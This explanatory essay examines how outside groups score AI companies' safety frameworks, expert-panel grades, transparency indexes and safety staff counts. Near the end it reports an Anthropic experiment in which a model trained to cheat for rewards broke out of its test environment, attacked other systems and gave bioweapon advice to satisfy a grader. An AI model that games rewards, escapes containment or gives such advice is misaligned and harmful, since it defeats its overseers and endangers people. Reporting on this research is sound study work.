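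Some low scores partly reflect disagreement about what a framework is for. METR notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use and do not focus solely on catastrophes. Cohere explicitly leaves out self-replicating AI, arguing that research on it is too immature. Even if Cohere is wrong about that, its score of 8% may not be a fair summary of its document.

G42's third place also needs a caveat, because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. A company advised by the people who wrote the criteria will tend to write a framework that meets them, even if the scorers don't favour it.

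### What a change of weights can do

Take Harrow and Pell again, and add a third invented company, Tarn. A scorer marks their frameworks on four criteria.

| | Harrow | Pell | Tarn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| Safeguards | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Outside testing | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Board oversight | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| **Total with weights of 25, 25, 25 and 25%** | 60.0% | 46.3% | 50.0% |
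| **Total with weights of 40, 40, 10 and 10%** | 46.5% | 63.5% | 50.0% |

With equal weights, Harrow comes first and Pell last. A second scorer accepts every mark but thinks thresholds and safeguards matter most, so Harrow's total becomes 0.4 × 25 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.1 × 90 + 0.1 × 75, which is 46.5%. Pell now comes first and Harrow last, although the frameworks haven't changed. Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because treating the four criteria as equally important is also a judgement.

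Changing the weights can also change the order at the top of the real table. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point because of its governance score. If governance counted for 10% and the other dimensions for 30% each, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 31%. But no reweighting would put Cohere first, because other companies match or beat it in every dimension. The weights matter most for companies with similar overall scores or different strengths.

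Readers interested in external accountability might well choose other weights. The criteria on publishing test results and those on reporting risks and governance to outsiders each count for 1.25% of the total, so a company that stopped publishing altogether would lose very little under either heading.

Anthropic's lead also depends on a version of its framework that it has since replaced. That version scored 50% on having a policy to pause development, a criterion worth 3.25% of the total. If the rewrite that GovAI describes cut this score to 10% and left the others unchanged, Anthropic would lose 1.3 points and fall just behind OpenAI. But the rewrite changed much else, and its new provisions for outside review might raise Anthropic's score.

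### The best of every framework

Stelling and colleagues also ask how well a company would score if it copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion. In the invented table, this company would take its thresholds and safeguards from Pell and the rest from Harrow. It would score 75, 75, 90 and 75%, which averages 78.8% with equal weights, well above any of the three companies in the table.

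For the twelve real companies, the same calculation gives 54%, three times the median. That figure comes from version 3 of the study (March 2026), which discusses Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework but does not score it.

Each provision behind the 54% is already in some company's framework. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company other than the leaders (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) scored highest. For example, G42 has a dedicated risk committee of managers, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills.

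But it may be easier to write such provisions than to follow all of them at once. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies with less capable models may face less pressure to carry out what they write, which makes it easier for them to write ambitious commitments. Taking the highest of twelve scores on every criterion also tends to select scores that were a little too generous, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower.

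### Would another reader give the same scores?

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, covered everything the companies had published, including system cards and research. By July 2025, SaferAI was rating their frameworks instead. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in the later round, but the change in scope can lower a company's score even if the company has changed nothing.

SaferAI's July 2025 scores allow a rough check on consistency. Anthropic received 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, all within two points of the later study. Scores on individual criteria differed more, even when the framework was the same. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that SaferAI had reviewed frameworks from that year, so it must have scored version 2 of OpenAI's, as Stelling and colleagues did. In SaferAI's July governance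 scores, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), OpenAI received 50% for deciding whether to go ahead and 50% for handling incidents. In the later study it received 75% and 25%, so its average for decision-making stayed at 28%.

So the totals seem steadier than the marks beneath them, at least when people from the same organisation do the scoring. A reader should be wary of quoting a single mark. (G42's mark for internal audit is 25% in the study's table of results and 10% in its text.)

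Readers from different organisations can reach opposite conclusions. On putting development on hold, Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50%, the joint highest score, and Google DeepMind 10%, while METR gave Google DeepMind a tick and xAI none. xAI had written that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances. A reader could take that as a promise about a model already in use, which would not count under METR's heading for development. Both readings are reasonable because the sentence is vague, but a score of 50% doesn't show that vagueness.

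### Multiplying instead of adding

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung had earlier proposed a different method in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Their rubric has seven criteria and 21 indicators, which are the individual items on which an index or rubric judges a company. Graders give each criterion a letter from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). The criteria fall into three categories: effectiveness (whether the framework would keep risks down if the company followed it), adherence (whether the company will follow it) and assurance (whether outsiders can be confident of both).

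Stelling and colleagues mostly leave the first two questions aside. They record whether a framework describes a process, and they acknowledge that a company could score well even if its thresholds were far too high or its auditors lacked expertise. A grader using the rubric, by contrast, has to judge whether the thresholds are any good. That judgment is closer to what people want to know, but it requires more expertise and leaves more room for dispute.

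In a footnote, the three authors suggest a formula for an overall grade:

(weight 1 × Effectiveness) × (weight 2 × Adherence) × (weight 3 × Assurance)

A single bad grade lowers the overall score much more when grades are multiplied than when they are added. For example, if the letters are converted to numbers between 0 and 1, Harrow might get 0.9 for effectiveness, 0.1 for adherence and 0.9 for assurance, while Pell gets 0.6 for each. Adding puts Harrow ahead by 1.9 to 1.8, but multiplying puts Pell ahead by 0.216 to 0.081. Multiplying seems right for adherence, because even an excellent framework doesn't protect anyone if the company ignores it.

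The weights in this formula don't affect the ranking, because every company's grade is multiplied by the same three weights. Changing a weight scales all the grades by the same factor. To make adherence count for more, a grader would have to raise its score to a power, for example by squaring it. That change is easy, but finding evidence of adherence is harder because a grader cannot get it from the framework alone.

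Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung hope that governments, researchers and civil society will use their rubric. They object to companies that "grade their own homework", and they think governments should ultimately decide whether a framework is adequate.

### Standards from older industries

Aircraft makers can draw on a long record of past failures when deciding how much risk to accept. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, so criteria from aviation may be unfair to them.

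*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards, mainly ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. It finds faults in both the frameworks and the standards. Campos and others from SaferAI co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent test of SaferAI's method.

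The standards explain better than the frameworks why a limit is set where it is. They treat risk as a combination of severity and likelihood, whereas the frameworks seldom connect their thresholds to either in a way that lets readers compare thresholds. OpenAI, for example, says how many deaths would count as severe harm but not what probability of that harm it would accept. The standards also call for sufficient resources across the company, a requirement that most frameworks leave vague or omit.

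The frameworks are stronger on issues specific to advanced AI. Some include channels for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly cover. OpenAI provides for outsiders to stress-test its safeguards, which the standards rarely mention. Standards also change slowly. The International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in under three years.

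Ziosi and colleagues find that the standards also give little guidance on who should be responsible in companies as different as Anthropic, which mainly makes AI, and Google, which has many other businesses. A criterion requiring a dedicated risk officer may therefore suit some companies better than others. But a company's size doesn't excuse missing the governance criteria altogether, since large firms ordinarily have board committees and internal audits.

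Criteria from older industries thus fit some dimensions better than others, and the scores show a similar pattern. A company that copied its peers' best provisions would score 75% on governance, where the median is 20%, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, where the median is 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have failed to adopt governance practices that already exist, but that nobody may yet know how to do some of the risk analysis. If so, Google DeepMind's 12% for governance is a more serious criticism than its 21% for analysis, even though the scores are fairly close.

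### Does detailed writing earn the points?

Amazon scored highest on security measures, at 74%. Its framework has nearly three pages on them, including the names of the encryption standards Amazon uses. xAI scored zero because it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". The scores are based on what each framework says, so xAI's actual security could be better than Amazon's.

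Google DeepMind lost points in a similar way. Version 2.0 of its framework named three internal councils that might review safety decisions. Version 3.0 mentions only an "appropriate governance function", so Stelling and colleagues lowered the score for advice and challenge. The councils may have continued to meet as before. Campos said Google scored low in the July 2025 ratings, despite some good safety research, because it makes few solid commitments.

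Critics can reasonably object that a company might raise its score just by improving how its framework is written. Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose practices that companies should document publicly. Detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, but the researchers consider that exposure part of the accountability a framework should provide.

The reply works for details like Amazon's. An auditor can check whether Amazon uses the encryption it names, but she cannot test xAI's sentence, because xAI decides what is "appropriate". An unwritten commitment is worse, because outsiders cannot know when it has been broken. Brundage (2026) makes the related point that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. A high score is therefore good evidence that a company has given outsiders something to check, but much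 weaker evidence that the company is safe.

On security and safeguards against misuse, companies can also earn points through strong outside verification, which Stelling and colleagues accept in place of a detailed description. A company that prefers not to publish its methods could therefore show them to an independent assessor instead. No company scored above 25% for such verification.

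## Grades from expert panels and transparency indexes

Stelling and colleagues scored companies only on the text of their frameworks. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade companies on their frameworks and many other things, including how they test models, what harm their products have done and how they treat employees who raise concerns. The fourth edition, Summer 2026, came out in July, and the institute's homepage listed no later edition in early December.

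### How the panel grades

The institute mainly chooses companies that have the most capable models on Arena, a public leaderboard, and continue to invest in new models. It also wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, which helps explain why Mistral is among the nine. The institute does not grade Amazon, Microsoft or NVIDIA, although all three have safety frameworks.

The institute then collects evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

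- **Risk assessment** (6 indicators): tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, and rewards for people who find flaws.
- **Current harms** (9): results on safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks, serious incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks** (4): SaferAI's four dimensions, from risk identification to governance.
- **Existential safety** (4): plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
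- **Governance and accountability** (4): the company's legal structure, plus three indicators on whistleblowing.
- **Information sharing** (10): technical openness, incident reporting, voluntary codes, and the company's stance on safety laws.

The evidence for this edition runs to 3 June 2026, so the grades take no account of OpenAI's later declaration that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Most of it comes from public documents. To fill the gaps, the institute sent each company 35 questions about whistleblowing policies, outside testing, safety teams and other matters that companies seldom publish. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times", according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. (The same story puts DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai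 eighth, which is the wrong way round.)

Seven reviewers received the evidence, and each graded the domains closest to their expertise. The institute describes what each letter grade should mean but sets no weights within a domain, so one reviewer can treat outside testing as the most important part of risk assessment while another barely counts it. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averages the six domains, counting an A+ as 4.3, an A as 4.0, an A- as 3.7, and so on down to 0 for an F.

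This freedom lets reviewers raise objections that a checklist would miss. For example, several companies rely heavily on interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of models. A checklist that included such research would give these companies credit for doing it, but one reviewer argued that interpretability is inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention".

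But the same freedom can make the grading uneven. This year the institute added military use as an indicator, and its evidence covers defence work by most of the nine companies. Reviewers explicitly weighed this work only for Anthropic, which they criticised for "questionable military engagements", though they still gave it the highest grade for current harms.

### The grades

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
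|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F |

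The lowest grades are for existential safety. Reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no explicit strategy for controlling AI more capable than people. These three still scored higher than the others because of their research and support for outside researchers. Some reviewers apply a very demanding standard. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that he wanted proof that the yearly risk of losing control could be as low as one in a hundred million, the level he cites for nuclear reactors. A company could do a lot of good research and still fall far short of that standard.

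Seven of the eight companies that the institute also graded in December 2025 have since lost ground:

| Company | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Change | Average of the summer letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | 2.55 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | 1.95 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | 1.05 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | 0.57 |
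| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | 0.68 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | 0.23 |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | – | 0.12 |

The changes at the top are too small to mean much. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03. If five reviewers graded each domain, one reviewer lowering one grade by a single step, such as from B to B-, would reduce the overall score by 0.01. Three such changes would account for OpenAI's drop. Two reviewers also left the panel and one joined, which is a bigger change than three slightly lower grades.

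Meta and xAI moved further, with Meta rising from sixth to fourth and xAI falling from fourth to seventh. Meta published a new, fuller framework in April 2026 and answered the survey this time, which it had not done for the Winter edition. xAI stopped answering. Answering the survey is itself one of the ten indicators for information sharing, but its direct effect is small. If the ten indicators counted equally, moving from F to A+ on that one would raise the overall score by only about 0.07. The indirect effect is probably larger, because reviewers have less evidence on testing and whistleblowing when a company doesn't answer.

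Grades for safety frameworks offer a rough check on the index's consistency, because some companies kept the same framework between editions. OpenAI's April 2025 framework was in force for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and is still listed in the institute's evidence for the later edition. OpenAI got a C+ both times. The framework listed for xAI, from August 2025, also predates the Winter edition, but xAI's grade fell from a D+ to a D. The reviewers may have come to expect more, or different reviewers may have read the text differently.

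Anthropic's framework grade instead rose from C+ to B-, although one reviewer complained that the company's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers praised the rewritten policy's detailed definitions and risk tiers, its responsible officer and its provisions for outside review, which evidently made up for the retreat. A reader who cares mainly about the promise to pause could easily take the higher grade to mean that Anthropic had strengthened it.

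### Recomputing the scores

For every company, averaging the published letter grades gives a lower overall score than the one the institute printed. Anthropic's six letters convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but the institute printed 2.66.

Rounding explains this. The institute seems to average the exact domain scores and then round each one down to a letter grade. A domain score of 2.6, for example, would appear as a C+, and anyone averaging the published letters would count it as 2.3. The overall grades fit this explanation. xAI's 0.65 is much closer to a D- (0.7) than to an F (0), but xAI got an F. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below a C+ (2.3), and the table gives it a C, although the report's results chapter gives it a C+.

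Rounding down hurts companies with many Fs most, because an F covers every score from 0 up to just under 0.7. It can also change the order of companies, as with Z.ai, which is ahead of Alibaba Cloud on the printed scores but behind it on the letters. Their printed scores differ by only 0.01, so neither order is reliable.

### Where xAI belongs

xAI is seventh overall but fifth on risk assessment and fifth on safety frameworks. Its overall place therefore depends on how much the other domains count, as the letter grades for xAI and the two companies just above it show:

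| | Printed overall score | All six domains | Without current harms | Risk assessment and safety frameworks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.85 |

On these figures, xAI would come fifth if current harms did not count, but the letter grades are coarse and the printed overall scores give a closer estimate. xAI's overall score of 0.65 means its six domain scores add up to about 3.9. Its F for current harms contributes between 0 and 0.7 of that, so its average for the other five domains must be between 0.64 and 0.78. The same reasoning puts Z.ai between 0.66 and 0.72 and Alibaba Cloud between 0.64 and 0.70, so the three companies are about level without current harms. On risk assessment and safety frameworks alone, xAI is ahead even after allowing for rounding.

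xAI did badly on current harms largely because of reports that people had used its model Grok to generate sexual abuse material on a large scale and to "nudify" people, including minors. Many readers will feel that a company with that record deserves to fail, whatever its framework contains. But somebody who wants to know which companies prepare for catastrophic risks is asking about something else, and would do better to read the domain grades than the overall one.

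The top of the ranking hardly depends on how the domains are weighted. In every domain, Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is higher than Meta's. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a C+ in risk assessment, though reviewers put OpenAI slightly ahead. Meta would lose fourth place to Alibaba Cloud only if current harms counted for about two-fifths of the total.

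### A D- for a framework that does not exist

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a D- for safety frameworks, although neither has published one. These grades seem inconsistent with the institute's scale, on which an F means "no credible framework" and a D means a weak one.

The institute gives two reasons. Reviewers gave some credit for signing general safety commitments, which in China means a set published by a research institute under the industry ministry. They also gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud credit for having dedicated safety teams. The commitments can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek signed the same Chinese text and got an F. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and also got an F, and one reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic". The remaining reason is the safety teams, which are good to have but are not a safety framework.

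Averaging may also have contributed to Z.ai's D-. If half the reviewers followed the scale and gave an F, while the other half gave a C- for good work elsewhere, the average would be 0.85, which is a D-. The published grade would be the same if every reviewer gave a D-. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers agreed that Z.ai deserved a little credit or disagreed sharply.

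China's regulations make the comparison even harder. American companies commonly write voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies often follow draft laws and government standards before they come into force. The institute gives reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules so that they don't mistake a different legal system for a lack of effort. This seems fair, but the institute itself writes that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect their regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership", so part of the credit for their grades may belong to the Chinese government.

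### What an outsider can check

Unlike Stelling and colleagues, the institute doesn't publish the reasoning behind each mark. It publishes the evidence it gave its reviewers and their main criticisms, but not who gave which grade or how much each indicator counted. Confidentiality presumably helps reviewers be frank about powerful companies. But it also means that although Mistral can dispute the evidence for its F, it can't find out which part decided the grade.

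The institute used journalism, court cases and benchmark results, but preferred companies' own documents where available. It concedes that it cannot verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", and that it often cannot distinguish poor safety work from poor disclosure. For instance, it could not assess how much companies spend on protecting their models' weights from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

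The institute's grades for safety frameworks and SaferAI's percentages rank the five companies that both assessed in nearly the same order. Anthropic is first, OpenAI second and xAI last in both rankings, which differ only on whether Meta or Google DeepMind comes third. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the institute took its indicators for this domain from SaferAI and drew on evidence that SaferAI supplied. If SaferAI's criteria leave out something important, the panel's evidence probably does too. But the panel did its own scoring and read newer versions of several frameworks, so the agreement is some evidence that different readers rank the frameworks similarly.

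The Future of Life Institute also has political aims. It promotes a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" on its website and asks visitors to take action. Some of its aims are reflected in the index. The institute organised a public statement of October 2025 that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable, and one indicator under information sharing records whether a company endorsed it. Another indicator covers a company's lobbying on AI safety laws. A company that sincerely thinks such laws are misguided will lose credit for opposing them, even if its own precautions are excellent.

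The institute's main safeguard is leaving the grading to reviewers, whom it chose for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Most are academics, including one who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The institute asks them to grade companies against fixed descriptions instead of ranking them against one another, and it uses the same search methods for every company. It also acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements. With these precautions, the institute is unlikely to be able to push a particular company's grade up or down. They offer less protection against a shared outlook, because the institute still chooses the reviewers and the indicators. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

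A shared outlook among panelists affects how high the grades are more than how the companies rank. A panel less worried about losing control of AI might have given the leading companies Bs for existential safety instead of the Ds this panel gave. It would probably still have ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind above Mistral, which has published no framework and whose leaders tend to dismiss such risks.

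### An index of disclosure

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids some of these problems by measuring less. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues launched the index in October 2023 with 100 indicators covering the data, labour and compute that go into a model, the model itself, and what happens once people use it. A company earns a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough.

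*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, reports an average score of 40 out of 100, compared with 58 in May 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and how people use their models and the effects of that use. The researchers introduced new indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the 18-point fall since 2024 doesn't measure how much more secretive the average company became.

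Suppose Harrow, the invented company from earlier sections, publishes a test in which outsiders got past its safeguards within an hour. Harrow earns the point for disclosing its test results, just as it would have if the safeguards had held. Pell, which publishes nothing, gets no point even if its safeguards are excellent. This scoring is right for a measure of disclosure but would be a serious fault in a measure of safety. IBM, for example, got nearly full marks for transparency but was one of the Seoul signatories without a safety framework.

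A disclosure score is also easier to check than an expert's grade, because anyone who doubts that a company has published its training compute can look for the figure. The Stanford researchers don't judge what companies disclose, but companies can improve their scores by publishing more, which gives outsiders more to judge.

### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman did most of the work on the AI Lab Watch scorecard. He began without funding or an organisation behind him, listing actions that companies could take to make AI safer and judging how far each company had taken them. In 2025 he replaced the scorecard with one written from scratch, which he announced in AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard*. He also started a second website to analyse companies' tests for dangerous capabilities, work he believed almost nobody else was doing.

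In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it then displayed so many scores, he replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any substitute then available.

Both websites are now out of date. According to the Future of Life Institute, Stein-Perlman last updated the second site on 1 September 2025 and AI Lab Watch two weeks later. The institute still uses his list of companies' safety research as evidence for existential safety, and adds newer papers and companies he did not cover. His scores are less useful now because some predate recent changes. For instance, he gave Meta 5% before it published its April 2026 framework.

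## Counting safety staff and safety research

A safety framework needs people to run its tests and build its safeguards. In 2026 a campaign group and a newspaper columnist each asked several frontier developers how many people they employ to do this work, and between them received one number.

### What the companies disclose

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked companies in the survey for its Summer 2026 index to name any teams "focused primarily on technical AI safety research", describe what those teams do, and give their approximate number of technical staff in full-time equivalents (two people working half time count as one). Companies had to count each person only once, under the person's main team. The institute's examples of technical safety research included tests for dangerous capabilities, interpretability, and scalable oversight (finding ways to supervise AI on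 work that people can't easily check).

Z.ai gave the only number, "10+", for a team called the Safety Center. OpenAI named two leaders and eight subteams or projects, including "Faithfulness & anti-scheming". Anthropic listed alignment science, interpretability, safeguards, its frontier red team (which looks for dangerous abilities in new models) "and more". Meta named two teams. Google DeepMind seems to have left this question blank, although it answered others in the same part of the survey.

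Even Z.ai's figure of ten or more people is hard to use, because they may do quite different work from the teams that the other companies named. Z.ai describes the Safety Center's work as immediate product safety, such as building classifiers and stopping users from getting around the model's safeguards. The survey asked companies to distinguish this from longer-term research, but Z.ai doesn't mention any.

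The names are still useful because an outsider can look up what OpenAI's interpretability team has published and notice if the team is missing from next year's answer. But an outsider can't tell from a team's name whether it has three members or three hundred.

### An estimate from public profiles

When OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to give Bloomberg Opinion columnist Parmy Olson their safety headcounts, she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to estimate them. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy, out of more than 11,000 employees at the four companies. Olson published the estimate in March in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026).

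That gives a safety share (safety work's part of a stated total, here all staff) of about 3.4%. Anthropic accounts for 119 of the 373, and the other three companies together account for 254. Olson does not break down the 254 by company, so her column doesn't give enough information to rank all four companies.

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages for people doing safety-related work. It defined this work broadly, including aligning models with human values, securing them, and preventing them from sending users into psychosis. It also considered people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws.

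The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It would miss anyone who works on safety but whose profile doesn't mention it, and Olson acknowledges that the count probably leaves out relevant staff. But people who take part in bug bounties are often not employees. If Glass.ai counted any of them among the 373, it included them in the numerator of the share but perhaps not in the denominator.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams' work, and that considerably more than 119 of its employees worked mainly on making advanced AI less dangerous. OpenAI said that its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said that it had an extensive team across the company. None of the three offered a better figure. xAI did not respond.

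If Glass.ai found only half of the safety staff, the true share would be about 6.8%. For the share to reach 20%, the four companies would need about 2,200 safety staff, and Glass.ai would have missed about five in every six. An undercount that large seems unlikely if "safety staff" means people in recognisable safety roles. It is much more plausible if the term includes every engineer whose work reduces some risk, which is roughly how Anthropic seems to use it.

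Olson treats the low share as a sign of the companies' priorities. She has a point, but one of her own examples also shows how much a small team can do. A core team of about a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 staff did most of its work on protein folding, which earned Demis Hassabis a Nobel Prize. Olson uses the example to show that technology companies get a lot of attention for humanitarian projects that occupy few of their staff. We can't tell from a safety team's small size alone whether it is neglected or very good.

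A headcount like Glass.ai's also doesn't record who leaves. The resignation in February of Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, would reduce Anthropic's total by one. Sharma wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" when he resigned.

### What counts as a safety job

The numbers are much smaller when they include only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. With this definition, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that Google DeepMind has 30 technical safety researchers and OpenAI has 15, out of 604 worldwide. These figures are informed guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn and published research.

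The estimate of fifteen people for OpenAI looks too low, at least for 2026, because it would mean fewer than two people for each of the eight subteams and projects that OpenAI named in the survey. Either OpenAI has hired many people since the estimate was made, or the estimate left out people whom OpenAI would include.

Companies have reason to define safety work more broadly than alignment research. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public statement of its safety goals, divides the company's preparations into security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic expects many of these goals to need people from many departments. An outside count of alignment researchers alone would miss most of this work.

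The choice of definition can reverse a comparison. Suppose the invented companies Harrow and Pell each have 1,000 employees, and an outsider adds one group of staff after another:

| Group added | Harrow | Pell | Harrow's running total | Pell's running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability researchers | 30 | 50 | 30 (3.0%) | 50 (5.0%) |
| Evaluation staff | 15 | 10 | 45 (4.5%) | 60 (6.0%) |
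| Security staff | 50 | 25 | 95 (9.5%) | 85 (8.5%) |
| Content moderators | 80 | 10 | 175 (17.5%) | 95 (9.5%) |

Pell has the larger safety staff until the outsider also counts security staff. Although only the definition of safety staff changes between rows, Harrow's share in the last row is nearly six times its share in the first and almost twice Pell's.

There are arguments for and against counting each of the added groups as safety staff. Evaluation staff run the tests that show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and a framework can hardly work without them. But some of the same people may spend much of their time measuring how well a model writes code, which helps to sell it. Security staff protect the model's weights, and a thief who gets the weights can remove the safeguards. But they also protect trade secrets and customers' data, as they would at any software company.

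Content moderators are the most doubtful of the three to count as safety staff if the subject is catastrophic risk. They deal with serious harms, such as sexual abuse material, and a company needs enough of them, but how many it needs depends largely on how many people use its products. Harrow may have the 80 moderators in the table only because it runs a popular chatbot, while Pell sells mainly to businesses.

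Companies could avoid most of this dispute by publishing a separate headcount for each group. Researchers could then exclude moderators when studying catastrophic risks and include them when studying harm to children. This would take little effort and reveal less about the companies' research than their job advertisements already do.

Anthropic's objection to the figure of 119 raises a different problem, which is that some people spend only part of their time on safety. Suppose 400 of Harrow's engineers each spend a twentieth of their time on safety reviews. Together they do as much safety work as 20 full-time staff, but a count of staff by main team would leave all of it out. Anthropic could therefore be right that counts like Glass.ai's miss a lot of safety work. But outsiders can't test this claim without figures, and a company that regards safety as its whole mission could describe almost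 any employee as working on it.

The share of staff who work on safety also depends on the total number of staff. If Harrow hires 250 salespeople, its 45 researchers and evaluators fall from 4.5% of staff to 3.6%, even though their work hasn't changed. Something similar has been happening at leading developers. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found that sales and related roles had risen over the past year from 17% to 31% of the jobs Anthropic advertised, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Counting only technical staff in the total would partly solve this problem, but much of the growth was in technical jobs helping customers to use AI. The number of staff who research and train models would be a better total, if companies disclosed it.

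Headcounts may also become less informative as AI does more of the work. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. More code does not mean proportionally more progress, but if models come to do safety research in the same way, ten researchers with plenty of computing power might achieve more than fifty with little. OpenAI already lists "Automating Alignment" among its safety projects.

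### Counting papers

Published research is public, unlike staff lists, so anyone can count it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reviewed the papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It found 80 relevant to developing AI without large-scale misuse or accidents, and sorted them into nine approaches.

The think tank focused more on finding gaps than on ranking the companies. It looked for approaches that had few or no papers and that companies had little incentive to take up. To judge those incentives, it considered the companies' reputations, the burden of regulation, and whether the research would make their products more useful. It found three such approaches: safety among several interacting AI systems, designing systems to be safe from the start, and "model organisms" of misalignment, which are models that researchers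 deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study how it happens.

That list is now partly out of date. In August 2026 Anthropic described such an experiment in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same cybersecurity simulations. A count of publications would give this experiment the same weight as a two-page note.

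A later analyst tried to compare the companies directly. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, running up to 2025, and used a language model to classify each by its title as safety, capabilities or something else. He estimated that the share of safety work was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic. The uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlapped or nearly did.

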